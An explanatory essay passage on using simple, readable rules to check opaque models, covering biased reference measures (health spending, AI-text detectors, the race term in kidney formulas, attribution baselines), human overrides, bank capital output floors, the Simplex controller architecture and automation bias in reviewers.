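Choosing a simple model sacrifices accuracy only where complexity improves predictions. On the credit card data, the lender's simple model had an 18% larger error than its complex one, so a ban on complex models would have made predictions less accurate. Courts face a different choice, because a formula that uses only age and previous convictions predicts rearrest about as well as COMPAS. Rudin and colleagues add that a judge who can see how many points a defendant received for age or criminal record can better weigh facts that the score leaves out, such as a new drug treatment programme.

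## Reference measures that look neutral but carry a bias

A readable model used to check an opaque one may itself be biased, though auditors usually treat it as a fair reference point. A rule is transparent if anyone can read it and recompute its answers, and neutral if its errors don't favour any group of people or any kind of answer. A rule can have either property without the other. For example, "Add 10 points for applicants from the north of the city" is transparent but not neutral, while a sealed lottery machine can be neutral even though nobody can see inside it.

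The bias is usually harder to spot than in the first example, because the wording of a rule rarely shows whom it favours. "Pick the longer answer" favours wordy language models, and squared error can favour predictions close to the average. In the cases below, the bias came from a proxy (a quantity measured in place of the one of interest), from the texts that defined normal writing, from an adjustment inside a formula, and from the choice of a zero point.

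### Spending as a measure of need

US health systems use commercial risk scores to choose patients for extra help with complex health problems. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined a widely used score in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. The score predicted how much each patient's care would cost, and health systems treated that prediction as a measure of how much help the patient needed.

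Health care spending depends on access to care as well as on illness, and the health system spends less on Black patients than on White patients with the same needs. Cost still seems a reasonable proxy for illness because sick people generally need more treatment, and the bills already exist as numbers that nobody has to interpret. Because of the spending gap, Black patients were considerably sicker at any given score, with more signs of uncontrolled illness. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that correcting this would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. If the number of places stayed the same, Black patients had been getting about 62% fewer places than they should have.

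The score was commercial software, but its bias came from spending, a quantity that anyone can understand. A simple baseline such as "help the patients whose care cost the most last year" would have the same fault. Testing the score against later spending would not have exposed the problem, because a model that predicted spending perfectly would have passed. Spending is a good reference for an insurer that wants to forecast its bills, but it is biased when used to measure need.

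### What a biased reference does to a review

Suppose two groups of 1,000 people each include 200 who need extra help. An opaque model flags all 400 of them and nobody else. Its overseers compare it with a simple rule based on spending, which finds all 200 in group A but only 120 of the 200 in group B, where people with the same illnesses receive less care.

The model and the rule disagree about 80 of the 2,000 people (4%), all of them in group B, where they make up 8% of the group. If the overseers take spending as the truth, 40% of the model's flags in group B look like false alarms, and none of those in group A do. They could easily conclude that the model is biased in favour of group B.

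The model treats the two groups equally, but if the reviewers side with the rule in half of the disagreements, they overturn 40 correct decisions in group B and none in group A. After the review, all 200 people in need in group A get help, but only 160 in group B do.

The same thing happens if the model makes mistakes. Suppose it misses 20 people in need in each group, and its misses in group B are unrelated to the rule's. Since the rule misses 40% of the people in need in group B, it will also miss 8 of the 20 people the model misses there.

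| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People in need whom the model finds | 180 | 180 |
| Model's misses that the rule catches | 20 | 12 |
| Model's correct decisions that the rule disputes | 0 | 72 |
| People in need who get help after the review | 190 | 150 |

Every disagreement in group A is a model error, so the review can only help there. In group B, the model is wrong in only 12 of 84 disagreements. If reviewers overrule it in half of those 12 cases and half of the other 72, they correct 6 mistakes and make 36 new ones.

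The harm would be smaller if the reviewers had other information, such as recent blood tests, because they would overturn fewer correct decisions. But if the developers had trained the model to predict spending, it would probably miss many of the same people in group B as the rule does, and the overseers would get no warning about them.

### Predictable text as a sign of machine writing

Many tools for detecting AI-written text measure how predictable the text is. A language model reads it and gives a probability to each token, based on the tokens before it. The average surprise is

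surprise = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n

where p₁ is the probability of the first token, p₂ that of the second, and so on. Researchers call this quantity entropy, or perplexity after they raise e to its power. AI-written text usually has a low value, because language models tend to choose likely words. Anyone with an open language model can recompute the number, and it contains no reference to who wrote the text. But "likely" means likely to a model that learned from a particular collection of texts, and people who write differently from that collection can get a misleading result.

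In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) tested seven detectors on 91 essays written by Chinese students for TOEFL, an English exam, and 88 essays written by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays as AI-generated, compared with 5% of the American ones. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector.

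The essays differed in more than their writers' first language, so Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT change the vocabulary and tested them again. The detectors flagged only 12% of the TOEFL essays after ChatGPT made the word choices sound more like a native speaker's, and 57% of the American essays after it simplified theirs. Flagging those American essays was not clearly a mistake, since ChatGPT had altered them. The TOEFL result is better evidence, because the detectors flagged fewer of those essays after an AI had edited them.

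*Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026) measured the surprise of the same essays with a newer language model, then did the same for texts in Czech.

| Texts | Average surprise | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| English: TOEFL essays | 2.50 | 0.39 |
| English: American eighth-graders' essays | 2.99 | 0.44 |
| Czech: learners' essays | 3.48 | 0.57 |
| Czech: native schoolchildren's essays | 3.19 | 0.49 |
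| Czech: thesis abstracts from before ChatGPT | 2.34 | 0.36 |
| Czech: published texts, mostly news | 3.30 | 0.27 |
| Czech: GPT-4o's imitations of the published texts | 2.14 | 0.29 |

In English, the learners' essays were more predictable than the American ones. If the values follow a bell curve, a cut-off that wrongly flags 5% of the American essays will flag about 27% of the TOEFL essays. In Czech, the learners' essays were less predictable than those of native speakers. Al Ali and colleagues explain that a limited vocabulary makes writing more predictable while spelling and grammar mistakes make it less predictable, and that mistakes matter more in Czech because its word endings are complicated.

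The Czech figures also show how much the results depend on the texts used to define normal. A cut-off of 2.72, halfway between the published texts and GPT-4o's imitations, would wrongly flag about 9% of the learners' essays and 17% of the native schoolchildren's. It would also flag about 85% of the thesis abstracts, because academic summaries are predictable whoever writes them.

### What newer detectors have changed

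Newer detectors are better, but some still flag learners' essays more often than native speakers' essays. Al Ali and colleagues ran a commercial detector, Plagramme, on the essays from 2023. It flagged none of the American essays and 23% of the TOEFL essays, compared with 48% for the best detector in the original study. Plagramme's scores had almost no correlation with surprise, so something else must explain the remaining gap. On the Czech essays, it showed no consistent bias against learners.

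Turnitin, which sells a detector to schools, reported that the detector's results differed significantly between native and non-native writers only in texts under 300 words, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026). The paper also mentions anecdotal evidence that detectors mistake the writing of autistic people, a group the earlier tests did not cover, for AI writing.

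Results vary greatly between detectors. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 detectors on more than 100,000 manuscripts that non-native writers sent to an editing company between 2018 and 2022. Nearly all the writing predates ChatGPT, so any flag is almost certainly wrong. The table shows results for five of the detectors, before and after a human editor improved the English.

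| Detector | Original flagged | Edited version flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| RADAR | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |

Log-rank is one of four simple token statistics in the test, and all four flagged practically everything. Part of the reason may be that Park and colleagues converted every detector's output to a scale from 0 to 1 and used 0.5 as the cut-off throughout, which may suit some detectors badly. The test also had no AI-written texts, so the 0.0% for Binoculars doesn't show that it can detect anything, since a program that always answered "human" would do just as well. There were no manuscripts by native speakers for comparison, and one of the researchers works for the editing company. After the same human editing, MAGE rated the manuscripts less likely to be AI-written and Fast-DetectGPT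 rated them more likely, so these detectors can't both be measuring only whether a machine wrote the text.

Much of the dispute over the leading commercial detectors has moved to texts that a person wrote with some help from AI. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that GPTZero and Pangram rarely label human essays "AI", but make many more false accusations if "mixed" labels also count. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), Pangram flagged 64–80% of lightly edited abstracts and GPTZero flagged 38–49%. Students who use AI to translate or correct their English are particularly at risk of being accused, even where their school allows it.

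### The race term in the kidney formula

Some formulas explicitly adjust for a group. Doctors use the level of creatinine, a waste product, along with details such as age and sex, to estimate how well a patient's kidneys filter blood. According to *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* (Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues, 2026), the first widely used equation, published in 1999, also included race, raising the estimate for every Black patient by 21%. A later equation raised it by 16%, and another, which used a second blood marker, by 8%. The original justification was that Black people have more muscle on average, a claim that Obayemi and colleagues call a misconception.

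A higher estimate means healthier kidneys, and in the US a patient who is not yet on dialysis can start to collect waiting time for a transplant only when the estimate falls to 20. If a White patient and a Black patient both have blood tests that give 18 without the race term, the White patient qualifies, but the Black patient's estimate is raised to 18 × 1.16 = 20.9. The Black patient has to wait until the unadjusted figure falls to 20 / 1.16, or 17.2. If kidney function declines by 1.5 units a year, falling from 20 to 17.2 takes nearly two years. *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient* followed a group of Black patients and found that they reached the threshold a median of 1.9 years earlier without the race term.

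An overseer using this formula to check an opaque model would have had the same problem as with the spending rule. If the model correctly judged that both patients qualified, the formula's result would have contradicted only the model's decision about the Black patient.

Studies disagreed about whether the race term made the estimate more accurate. Laboratories can measure kidney filtration directly, but the procedure is too laborious for routine use. The study of waiting times found that estimates with the race term matched these measurements less closely than estimates without it, and were too high at the low levels of kidney function where doctors consider a transplant. An earlier study of the same cohort had found that the race term improved the match over the whole range of kidney function. The two results could both be right, because an adjustment can reduce the average error while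 increasing the error near the threshold, which matters most for transplants.

*Prevalence of Chronic Kidney Disease Among Black Individuals in the US* estimated that simply dropping the race term would classify 981,038 more Black adults as having chronic kidney disease, raising the share from 5.8% to 10.4%. *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation* reports that some people worried about the effect on medication doses. A task force of two kidney organisations spent ten months comparing 26 ways of estimating kidney function before it recommended an equation without race in 2021.

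Starting in July 2022, the US transplant network banned race-based estimates. In January 2023, it told hospitals to search old records for Black patients who would have qualified earlier under the new equation and to credit them with the lost time. HealthDay reports that 21,119 patients had received a credit by June 2025. The median credit was 1.7 years and the average was 2.4 years, for a total of 51,061 years.

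The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026) reports that the rate for Black patients rose by 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings after the change and then levelled off, while the rate for other patients did not change significantly. Fewer than one in three Black candidates received a credit. Some of the rest had learned of their kidney disease only when they needed emergency dialysis, so they had no earlier result to correct. Others had probably had a test that the hospital could not find. At the Chicago centre that Obayemi and colleagues studied, 109 of 274 potentially eligible patients gained time, and another 104 did not because the centre had no suitable laboratory results for them.

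### A blank that is not empty

The last case concerns attribution methods, such as saliency maps, which score how much each part of an input contributed to a model's output. Researchers often test these methods by deletion: they replace the supposedly most important parts with a blank value, one after another, and measure how fast the model's output falls. A faster fall counts as a better explanation. Researchers also call the blank value a baseline, and it is supposed to represent "no information".

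A very simple model shows why the choice of blank matters. Suppose a lender calculates risk as

risk = 3 × late payments + 1 × credit cards

An applicant with one late payment and five cards scores 8. Saliency, an attribution method, uses only the weights, so it ranks late payments first. Gradient-Input, another attribution method, multiplies each weight by the applicant's value, so it ranks cards first, with 5 points against 3. The table shows how the risk falls under each order, first with zero as the blank and then with an average applicant's values of 0.2 late payments and four cards.

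| Blank | Cards removed first | Late payments removed first | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 8 → 3 → 0 | 8 → 5 → 0 | Gradient-Input |
| Average applicant | 8 → 7 → 4.6 | 8 → 5.6 → 4.6 | Saliency |

This applicant's five cards add the most risk if we compare the applicant with someone who has no cards and no late payments, but the late payment adds the most if we compare them with a typical applicant, because five cards is close to normal. Both comparisons are reasonable, and the model doesn't determine which one is right.

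*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) proves that with zero as the blank, Gradient-Input and three related methods are optimal for any linear model. It also states that Saliency is optimal if the blank adds random noise between 0 and 1, but the proof has a sign error. Adding this noise to a feature raises the output by half the feature's weight on average, so the output stays lowest if the features with the smallest weights come first, which is the reverse of Saliency's order. Saliency would be optimal if the noise were subtracted instead. The broader conclusion that the best order depends on the blank still holds, because the best order is determined by the weights alone with noise and by the weights multiplied by the values with zero.

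Neural networks have the same problem. Picard and colleagues tested more than 15 attribution methods on an image classifier and found that their ranking on the deletion test changed a great deal depending on the blank used to replace deleted pixels. Rankings on the insertion test, which starts with a blank image and adds the important pixels, were steadier on this classifier. But about 80% of the insertion score came from images unlike anything in the training data, so the test may mostly measure how the classifier handles such images.

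They propose two criteria for a good blank: it should remove information, and the altered image should still resemble the images the model was trained on. None of the existing blanks they tested met both. The classifier often classified an image made entirely of the blank as some object with high confidence. Filling the gap with realistic scenery can fail in another way. If a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them, an image generator that replaces the snow will probably add more snow, which would hide the classifier's reliance on it.

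Picard and colleagues therefore searched for an image that brings the activity just before the classifier's last layer to zero. This gave a better compromise between the two criteria. But the image is different for every model and nobody could work it out by hand, which makes it somewhat less transparent.

### Checking the reference

The most direct check is to measure the reference's errors separately for each group, using an outcome closer to what matters. In the two-group example, the spending rule labels 96% of people correctly overall, but it misses 40% of those in need in group B and none in group A. For a kidney formula, the better outcome is directly measured filtration, and for a text detector it is writing of known origin. The check should focus on cases where a decision could change, such as patients with estimates near 20.

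Counting diagnosed illnesses improves on counting dollars spent on care, but it may have a similar bias, because people who rarely see a doctor also get fewer diagnoses. Testing a random sample from each group would avoid this bias, although it costs more.

Small samples can also hide a difference. Plagramme's 23% on 91 TOEFL essays has a margin of error of about nine percentage points. It flagged none of 29 essays by advanced learners of Czech, but a detector that wrongly flags 10% of such essays would flag none in about one of every 20 samples that size.

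Using several references helps if they are likely to have different biases. A rule based on blood tests would disagree with the spending rule about people in group B far more often than in group A, which would prompt someone to look into both. Adding counts of doctor's visits and prescriptions would help much less, since both depend on access to care, just as spending does. Agreement among many references can be misleading for the same reason. All seven detectors that Liang and colleagues tested wrongly flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays. If each had independently flagged 61% of the essays, all seven would have flagged only about three of the same ones.

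A zero point needs a stated reason that others can dispute, such as "We compare with the average applicant because the lender wants to know what sets this person apart." "We used zero" usually just describes a default setting. An analyst can also repeat the test with a second defensible zero point and report whether the ranking changes, and can run the model on the zero point alone to check whether it gives no strong answer. The fixed 0.5 in Park and colleagues' test suggests that cut-offs also need a stated reason and a check against alternatives.

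### Whether a visible bias is easier to correct

Defenders of simple rules can reply that a bias in a rule anyone can read is easier to find and fix than one hidden in an opaque model. The kidney formula supports them, because its race term was a printed number and anyone could calculate its effect on any patient. After the transplant network decided to remove the term, hospitals could recalculate a patient's estimate from a years-old laboratory result and work out how much waiting time the patient had lost. If a secret commercial score had caused the same delay, hospitals would have needed the company's help and the version of the software used at the time. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) reports that a growing number of medical specialties and institutions have since moved away from formulas that use race.

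Although the race term was visible from 1999, the task force recommended removing it only in 2021. Many doctors had evidently accepted the explanation about muscle mass. McGovern's *From Equation to Equity* (2026) notes that health systems adopted the new equation unevenly after the recommendation. Stanford Health Policy's *Removing Race Adjustment in Chronic Kidney Disease Care* describes a study which found that changing the equation is unlikely to be enough for equal care, because other inequalities remain.

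The reply is also weaker for the other three cases, where the bias isn't written in the rule. Race doesn't appear in the rule "Help the patients whose care cost the most", and first language doesn't appear in the formula for surprise. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias in a commercial score by comparing it with patients' health, and an auditor would have to do the same for a one-line spending rule. Transparency helps more once someone has found the problem, because they can then see which part of the rule to change.

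## Deciding what happens when baseline and model disagree

Paul Meehl's 1954 book on clinical and statistical prediction contains the standard example of when to overrule a formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. If someone then learns that the professor has just broken a leg, nobody should stick with the 90%, even though the formula is sound. Broken legs are so rare that the past cases used to build the formula probably contained none, so the formula gives them no weight. But anyone can verify the broken leg, and it means the professor almost certainly won't go.

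The case for letting people overrule a simple rule rests on facts like this. The case against is that people find broken legs everywhere.

### When an override helps

For a yes-or-no prediction where both kinds of error are equally bad, overriding the formula helps only if the new fact makes the formula more likely to be wrong than right. Reviewers can fail this test even when their hunches are informative.

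Suppose a formula is right in 800 of 1,000 cases, and 20 of its 200 errors are true broken legs. A reviewer who overrides it in only those 20 cases raises accuracy from 80% to 82%. Suppose the reviewer then overrides it in another 100 cases because something seems off, and the formula is wrong in 30 of them. These hunches are informative, since the formula is wrong more often in these cases than in general. But the reviewer corrects 30 errors and makes 70 new ones, so accuracy falls to 78%.

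If the errors have different costs, the reviewer should override when

chance the formula is wrong × cost of its error > chance it is right × cost of the opposite error

If a bad loan costs a lender five times as much as wrongly refusing a good one, the lender should overrule an approval once the chance of default is above one in six. Overrides can therefore be sensible even when they lower accuracy.

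In *Clinical versus actuarial judgment* (1989), Dawes, Faust and Meehl describe an experiment on diagnosing progressive brain dysfunction. A formula classified 83% of new cases correctly. Experienced clinicians who saw the same data got 58% right, and those who also saw the formula's output got 75%, less than they would have got by always following the formula.

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) found a similar pattern at 15 firms in *Discretion in Hiring*. The firms had introduced a test that rated job applicants green, yellow or red. Managers could still hire a yellow applicant when a green one was available, and those who made more of these exceptions hired workers who left sooner. The researchers found no sign that the exceptions led to higher productivity that might have offset the shorter stays.

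Some people override algorithms well. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendations. About 10% of the judges did better than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the rest did worse. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a child welfare hotline where a technical fault had produced some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, although nobody had told them about the fault, because they had information about the families besides the score.

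An organisation can find out which kind of reviewer it has by recording each override, the reason for it and the eventual outcome. US bank regulators used to recommend this. According to the FDIC's version of their earlier guidance (2024), frequent overrides, or overrides that consistently improve the results, are often a sign that the model needs revision.

### How much authority to give the baseline

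Reviewers can overrule a model as well as a rule, and a baseline can have more or less influence on whether they do. Suppose the lender's model labels an applicant as safe, the scorecard labels them as likely to default, and they would in fact repay. The harm from the scorecard's mistake depends on how much influence the scorecard has over the decision.

| What the scorecard can do | Result of its mistake |
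|---|---|
| Inform | The loan officer sees both labels and may ignore the scorecard |
| Trigger a review | Someone has to read the file, and the applicant waits |
| Set a limit | The lender offers a smaller loan or sets more money aside |
| Take over | The lender refuses the loan |

A baseline that can override the model needs a trigger other than disagreement. When there are only two possible labels, a lender that lets its scorecard decide every disagreement gets exactly the same results as it would from the scorecard alone, so it doesn't need the model.

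### Benchmarks in bank guidance

Under US bank regulators' guidance, benchmarks only inform a bank's judgment of a model. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued jointly with two other agencies on 17 April 2026, replaced guidance from 2011. Experts would normally assess whether a model's design makes sense before a bank relies on it. For some models, the agencies write, interpretability measures or "benchmarking to other models" may be more practical. A bank with a neural network for credit risk could therefore build a readable scorecard and study where the two differ.

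A bank isn't obliged to do this. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and the agencies won't criticise a bank just for not following it, although they can still act against unsafe practices.

The earlier guidance called for banks to investigate the source and size of any discrepancy between a model and its benchmark. It also warned that the benchmark is only an alternative prediction, so a difference doesn't prove the model wrong, and that a close match can give false comfort. The new text has no such passage on benchmarks, though it asks banks to consider whether several models depend on the same data or assumptions.

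A benchmark that informs staff but cannot change decisions itself does little harm when it is wrong. Staff may lose time or adjust a good model unnecessarily, but no customer's loan changes automatically. The larger risk is that people ignore the benchmark when it is right.

The new guidance also leaves gaps. It excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them, so a scorecard made up by hand may not be subject to the checks that apply to the model it is compared with. It also excludes generative and agentic AI, so a bank that uses a language model to assess loan files has to decide for itself what controls are appropriate.

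### Letting a simple rule call for a review

Hospital laboratories have long used a simple rule, called a delta check, to decide which test results need a second look. A computer compares a patient's new result with their previous one, and if the difference is above a fixed limit, the laboratory holds the new result until someone has looked at it. The baseline is the assumption that the patient hasn't changed much. The check is meant to catch errors such as swapped blood samples, which the analysing machine can't detect because it measures the wrong person's blood just as accurately.

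Sick people's blood often changes, so many alerts are false alarms. Each one takes staff time and may delay an urgent result. A laboratory can raise the limit to get fewer alerts, but it will then miss more swapped samples.

Reviewers' mistakes can do more harm than the delay that review causes. In the earlier case, the lender's model and scorecard disagree about 1,200 applicants, and the model is wrong about 100 of them. Reviewing them all at ten minutes per file takes 200 hours. Reviewers who correct 80 of the 100 errors improve accuracy only if they wrongly overturn fewer than 80 of the model's 1,100 correct decisions, or about 7%.

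### The output floor as a limit

Banks must fund part of their lending with capital, mainly shareholders' money, which absorbs losses when borrowers default. The required amount depends on the bank's risk-weighted assets. A €100 loan with a risk weight of 50% counts as €50, and a riskier loan counts for more. Regulators publish a standard formula for the weights. It is much longer than a scorecard, but anyone with the loan data can recompute the result. Large banks may use their own models instead if their supervisor approves.

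Banks' models can disagree about the same loans. *Do Not Blame Basel* (Arnal and Lannoo, 2026) describes a 2013 exercise in which the Basel Committee, the international group that sets bank standards, had 32 banks assess the same hypothetical loans. For a bank with a capital ratio of 10%, the choice of model could move the ratio by up to two percentage points in either direction, though the effect was below one point for 22 of the banks.

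The committee responded with a limit called the output floor:

risk-weighted assets = the larger of (own models' total) and (72.5% of the standard formula's total)

In the committee's example, a bank's total is 76 using its models and 140 under the standard formula. The floor is 0.725 × 140 = 101.5, so the bank must use that instead of 76. If it must hold capital worth 8% of its total, the floor raises its requirement from 6.08 to 8.12. The requirement would be 11.2 under the standard formula alone, so the bank still benefits from its models, but less than it would without the floor.

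The EU has applied the floor since January 2025 and is raising it in steps. The table shows the effect on the same bank.

| Year | Floor as a share of the standard total | Risk-weighted assets the bank must use | Capital at 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 50% | 76 (floor of 70 has no effect) | 6.08 |
| 2026 | 55% | 77 | 6.16 |
| 2027 | 60% | 84 | 6.72 |
| 2028 | 65% | 91 | 7.28 |
| 2029 | 70% | 98 | 7.84 |
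| From 2030 | 72.5% | 101.5 | 8.12 |

The floor applies to a bank's total, so an error in the standard formula does no harm unless that total is low enough for the floor to take effect. When the floor takes effect, the bank has to hold too much capital against loans whose risk the formula overstates. This is a particular problem for loans to companies without a credit rating, because the standard formula normally gives them a risk weight of 100%, however safe they are. Most companies in the EU have no credit rating.

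Until the end of 2032, EU banks may use a risk weight of 65% for some of these companies when they calculate the floor. On a €100 loan, that cuts the capital needed under the full floor from €5.80 to €3.77. But a company qualifies only if the bank estimates its chance of default at 0.5% or less, so the correction to the standard formula relies on the kind of estimate the floor was designed to limit.

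### The dispute over the floor

The floor is law in the EU, but it may change before it reaches 72.5%. In *Competitiveness of the Banking Sector and the Single Market in Banking* (2026), published in July, the European Commission promises "clear proposals" on the floor and its temporary exceptions. Roux (2026), in *EU Commission cautiously frames sensitive debate on banking reforms*, expects legislation to be proposed early in 2027. France's bank regulator wants permanent changes, while supervisors in Finland and the Netherlands are resisting the push for relief, according to Wilkes (2026), in *French regulator wants permanent changes to EU’s output floor*.

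One argument for relief is that supervisors have already fixed the models. Alexander (2026), in *Senior French bank regulator calls for output floor reforms*, attributes this view to a senior official at the French regulator. The argument has some support. Between 2016 and 2021, a European Central Bank review produced more than 5,000 findings and raised risk-weighted assets by about €275 billion, or 12% on the models it covered. Arnal and Lannoo reply that large differences between banks remained afterwards. The 2013 exercise can't be used to measure those remaining differences because it took place before the review. Arnal and Lannoo also suspect that many banks worry less about their ability to lend than about losing an advantage they had come to rely on.

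The UK's floor takes effect on 1 January 2027 under the Prudential Regulation Authority's *PS1/26* (2026), and its transitional period is expected to end on 1 January 2030, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *prudential regulation in 2026*. In March 2026, US regulators instead proposed removing most of the banks' own models for credit and operational risk, which would leave little for a general floor to limit. For trading risks, where models would remain, a bank could in some cases use the standard result when it is lower than the model's, so the simple formula would act as a ceiling instead of a floor.

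### A simple controller that takes over

Some decisions leave no time for review. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), the computer scientist Lui Sha proposed the Simplex architecture. It has a controller that performs well but is too complex to verify, a simple controller that engineers have verified, and a monitor that switches control between them.

Sha introduces the idea with a program that sorts a list. Suppose engineers can prove that a slow sorting program works but can't prove the same of a faster one. They run the fast program first and check its output with a single pass through the list. If any item is out of order, they run the slow program. They also restrict the fast program to rearranging items, so that it can't lose or change any. This procedure always sorts the list correctly and is usually fast.

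Physical systems are harder to handle because a bad command may be impossible to undo. Engineers therefore calculate a recovery region, which contains every state from which the simple controller can still bring the system to safety. The monitor switches to the simple controller before the complex one can take the system out of that region.

A car approaching an obstacle shows how the calculation works. The simple controller brakes as hard as it can, and

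stopping distance = speed² / (2 × deceleration)

A car travelling at 20 metres per second that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop. Suppose the monitor checks twice a second and the complex controller could, at worst, accelerate by 2 metres per second squared between checks. The car would then travel 10.25 metres before the next check, reach 21 metres per second and need another 44.1 metres to stop. The monitor must therefore switch to braking when the obstacle is about 54 metres away rather than 40.

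The guarantee holds only if the figures it relies on are accurate. If the road is wet and the brakes slow the car at only 4 metres per second squared, the car in this worst case hits the obstacle at about 9 metres per second (34 km/h). Engineers could assume wet roads all the time, but the monitor would then take over about 11 metres earlier and often brake when the complex controller would have steered smoothly round the obstacle. A faulty speed sensor could also invalidate the guarantee, because the monitor would be using the wrong speed.

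Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, which had a sophisticated flight controller and a simpler backup based on the control laws of the older 747. Pilots had decades of experience with those laws. Lending has no equivalent backup, since refusing a loan protects the lender but not an applicant who would have repaid it.

### How firms adapt to a known rule

A firm that knows the baseline and its consequences can change its behaviour to suit them. For instance, the output floor changes which loans are attractive to a bank. Two €100 loans might both have a standard risk weight of 100%, while the bank's own model assigns 30% to the safer one and 90% to the riskier one.

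| Capital needed at 8% | Safer loan | Riskier loan |
|---|---|---|
| Own model sets the requirement | €2.40 | €7.20 |
| Floor sets the requirement | €5.80 | €5.80 |

When the floor sets the requirement, the riskier loan needs no more capital than the safer one and probably earns more interest. This gives the bank a reason to swap safe loans for risky ones, the opposite of what a safety rule should encourage. The incentive is limited because risky loans also raise the total from the bank's own models. The bank in the committee's example could add about 146 of new lending like the riskier loan before its own models set the requirement again.

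The incentive to adapt remains when the baseline is removed. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) studied German banks after regulators let them use their own models. The models systematically underestimated defaults. Loans under the new approach had lower risk weights than those under the old one but defaulted more often. The banks also charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests they knew the loans were riskier.

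A rule that triggers a review whenever the model and baseline disagree can lead a firm to make its model copy the baseline. Suppose the lender's vendor wants fewer reviews and has the model copy the scorecard's label for 600 of the 1,200 disputed applicants. The disagreement rate falls from 12% to 6%, which looks like an improvement. But the scorecard is wrong about 550 of those 600, so the model's error rate rises from 10% to 15%. The lender could discover this by also reviewing a random sample of cases in which the two agree.

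Similarly, if a complex controller in Simplex learns by trial and error while the backup prevents every crash, it may never learn to stay away from the boundary. Designers can reduce this risk by treating each takeover during training as a failure.

Keeping the rule secret would make it harder to exploit, but a bank can't plan its capital around a secret formula, and an applicant can't contest one. Random checks are a better compromise because everyone can know that they happen without knowing which cases they will cover.

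### What reviewers do with a score

Most of these arrangements eventually depend on a person who reviews the case alongside the baseline's and the model's answers. The answers on the screen usually influence that person's judgment. Psychologists use the term anchoring for the influence of a number someone has already seen. In a 1974 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and asked people what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel had stopped at 10 and 45% when it had stopped at 65.

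Unlike the wheel, a risk score usually contains information, so moving towards it is often sensible. Researchers measure the movement with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a loan officer first estimates a 30% risk, sees a score of 70% and settles on 50%, the officer has given the score a weight of 0.5. Good reviewers give a lot of weight to correct advice and little to wrong advice.

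Experience only partly protects people from following a model's wrong suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every experience level were right about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced group was right 20% of the time and the most experienced 45%.

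*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people can correct a model more easily when they can see how it reached its answer. It reports a series of experiments with 3,800 participants. In the first, 1,250 people estimated the prices of New York apartments. Four groups had help from a linear model, which used either two features or eight and showed either its weights or only its predictions. A fifth group had no model.

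People who saw the two-feature model's weights were better at working out what it would predict, but they did not follow its predictions more closely. One unusual apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model priced it far too high because it gave so much weight to bathrooms. Participants who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than those who couldn't. The researchers think this is likely because the weights overloaded people with information, so they paid less attention to the apartment. In a later experiment, a note pointing out unusual features largely removed the disadvantage. A loan officer may therefore get more help from a note such as "this applicant has no credit history" than from a full display of the scorecard's points.

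In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) asked 554 online participants to estimate the risk that defendants would fail to appear in court or be rearrested if released before trial. Each participant assessed 25 defendants, and some also saw a risk model's estimates. Those estimates improved their predictions, but they still did worse than the model alone and couldn't judge the model's accuracy or their own.

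Participants also used the same score differently depending on the defendant's race. When the model's estimate was higher than people's unaided estimates, it pushed predictions up about 26% more strongly for Black defendants than for white ones. Testing the model alone could not have revealed this, because the bias arose in how people responded to it. The participants were not judges, so the effect might be larger or smaller in court.

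People working with a model often do worse than the model alone. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of people alone or AI alone. The combination tended to help when people alone did better than the AI alone.

### Adding a second opinion

Showing a baseline's answer beside the model's gives people a second opinion, which might make them rely less on the model. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) tested the effect of second opinions in three experiments in *Does More Advice Help?*, although theirs came from another person or another AI model, not a readable rule. When participants always saw both opinions, they followed wrong AI advice less often, but they also rejected correct AI advice more often. This pattern was the same whether the second opinion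 came from a person or an AI model.

In some cases, participants did better when they could choose when to ask another person for an opinion. They could then follow less of the wrong advice without rejecting more of the good advice. For the loan officer, this would mean showing the scorecard on request, but an officer who is confidently wrong may never ask.

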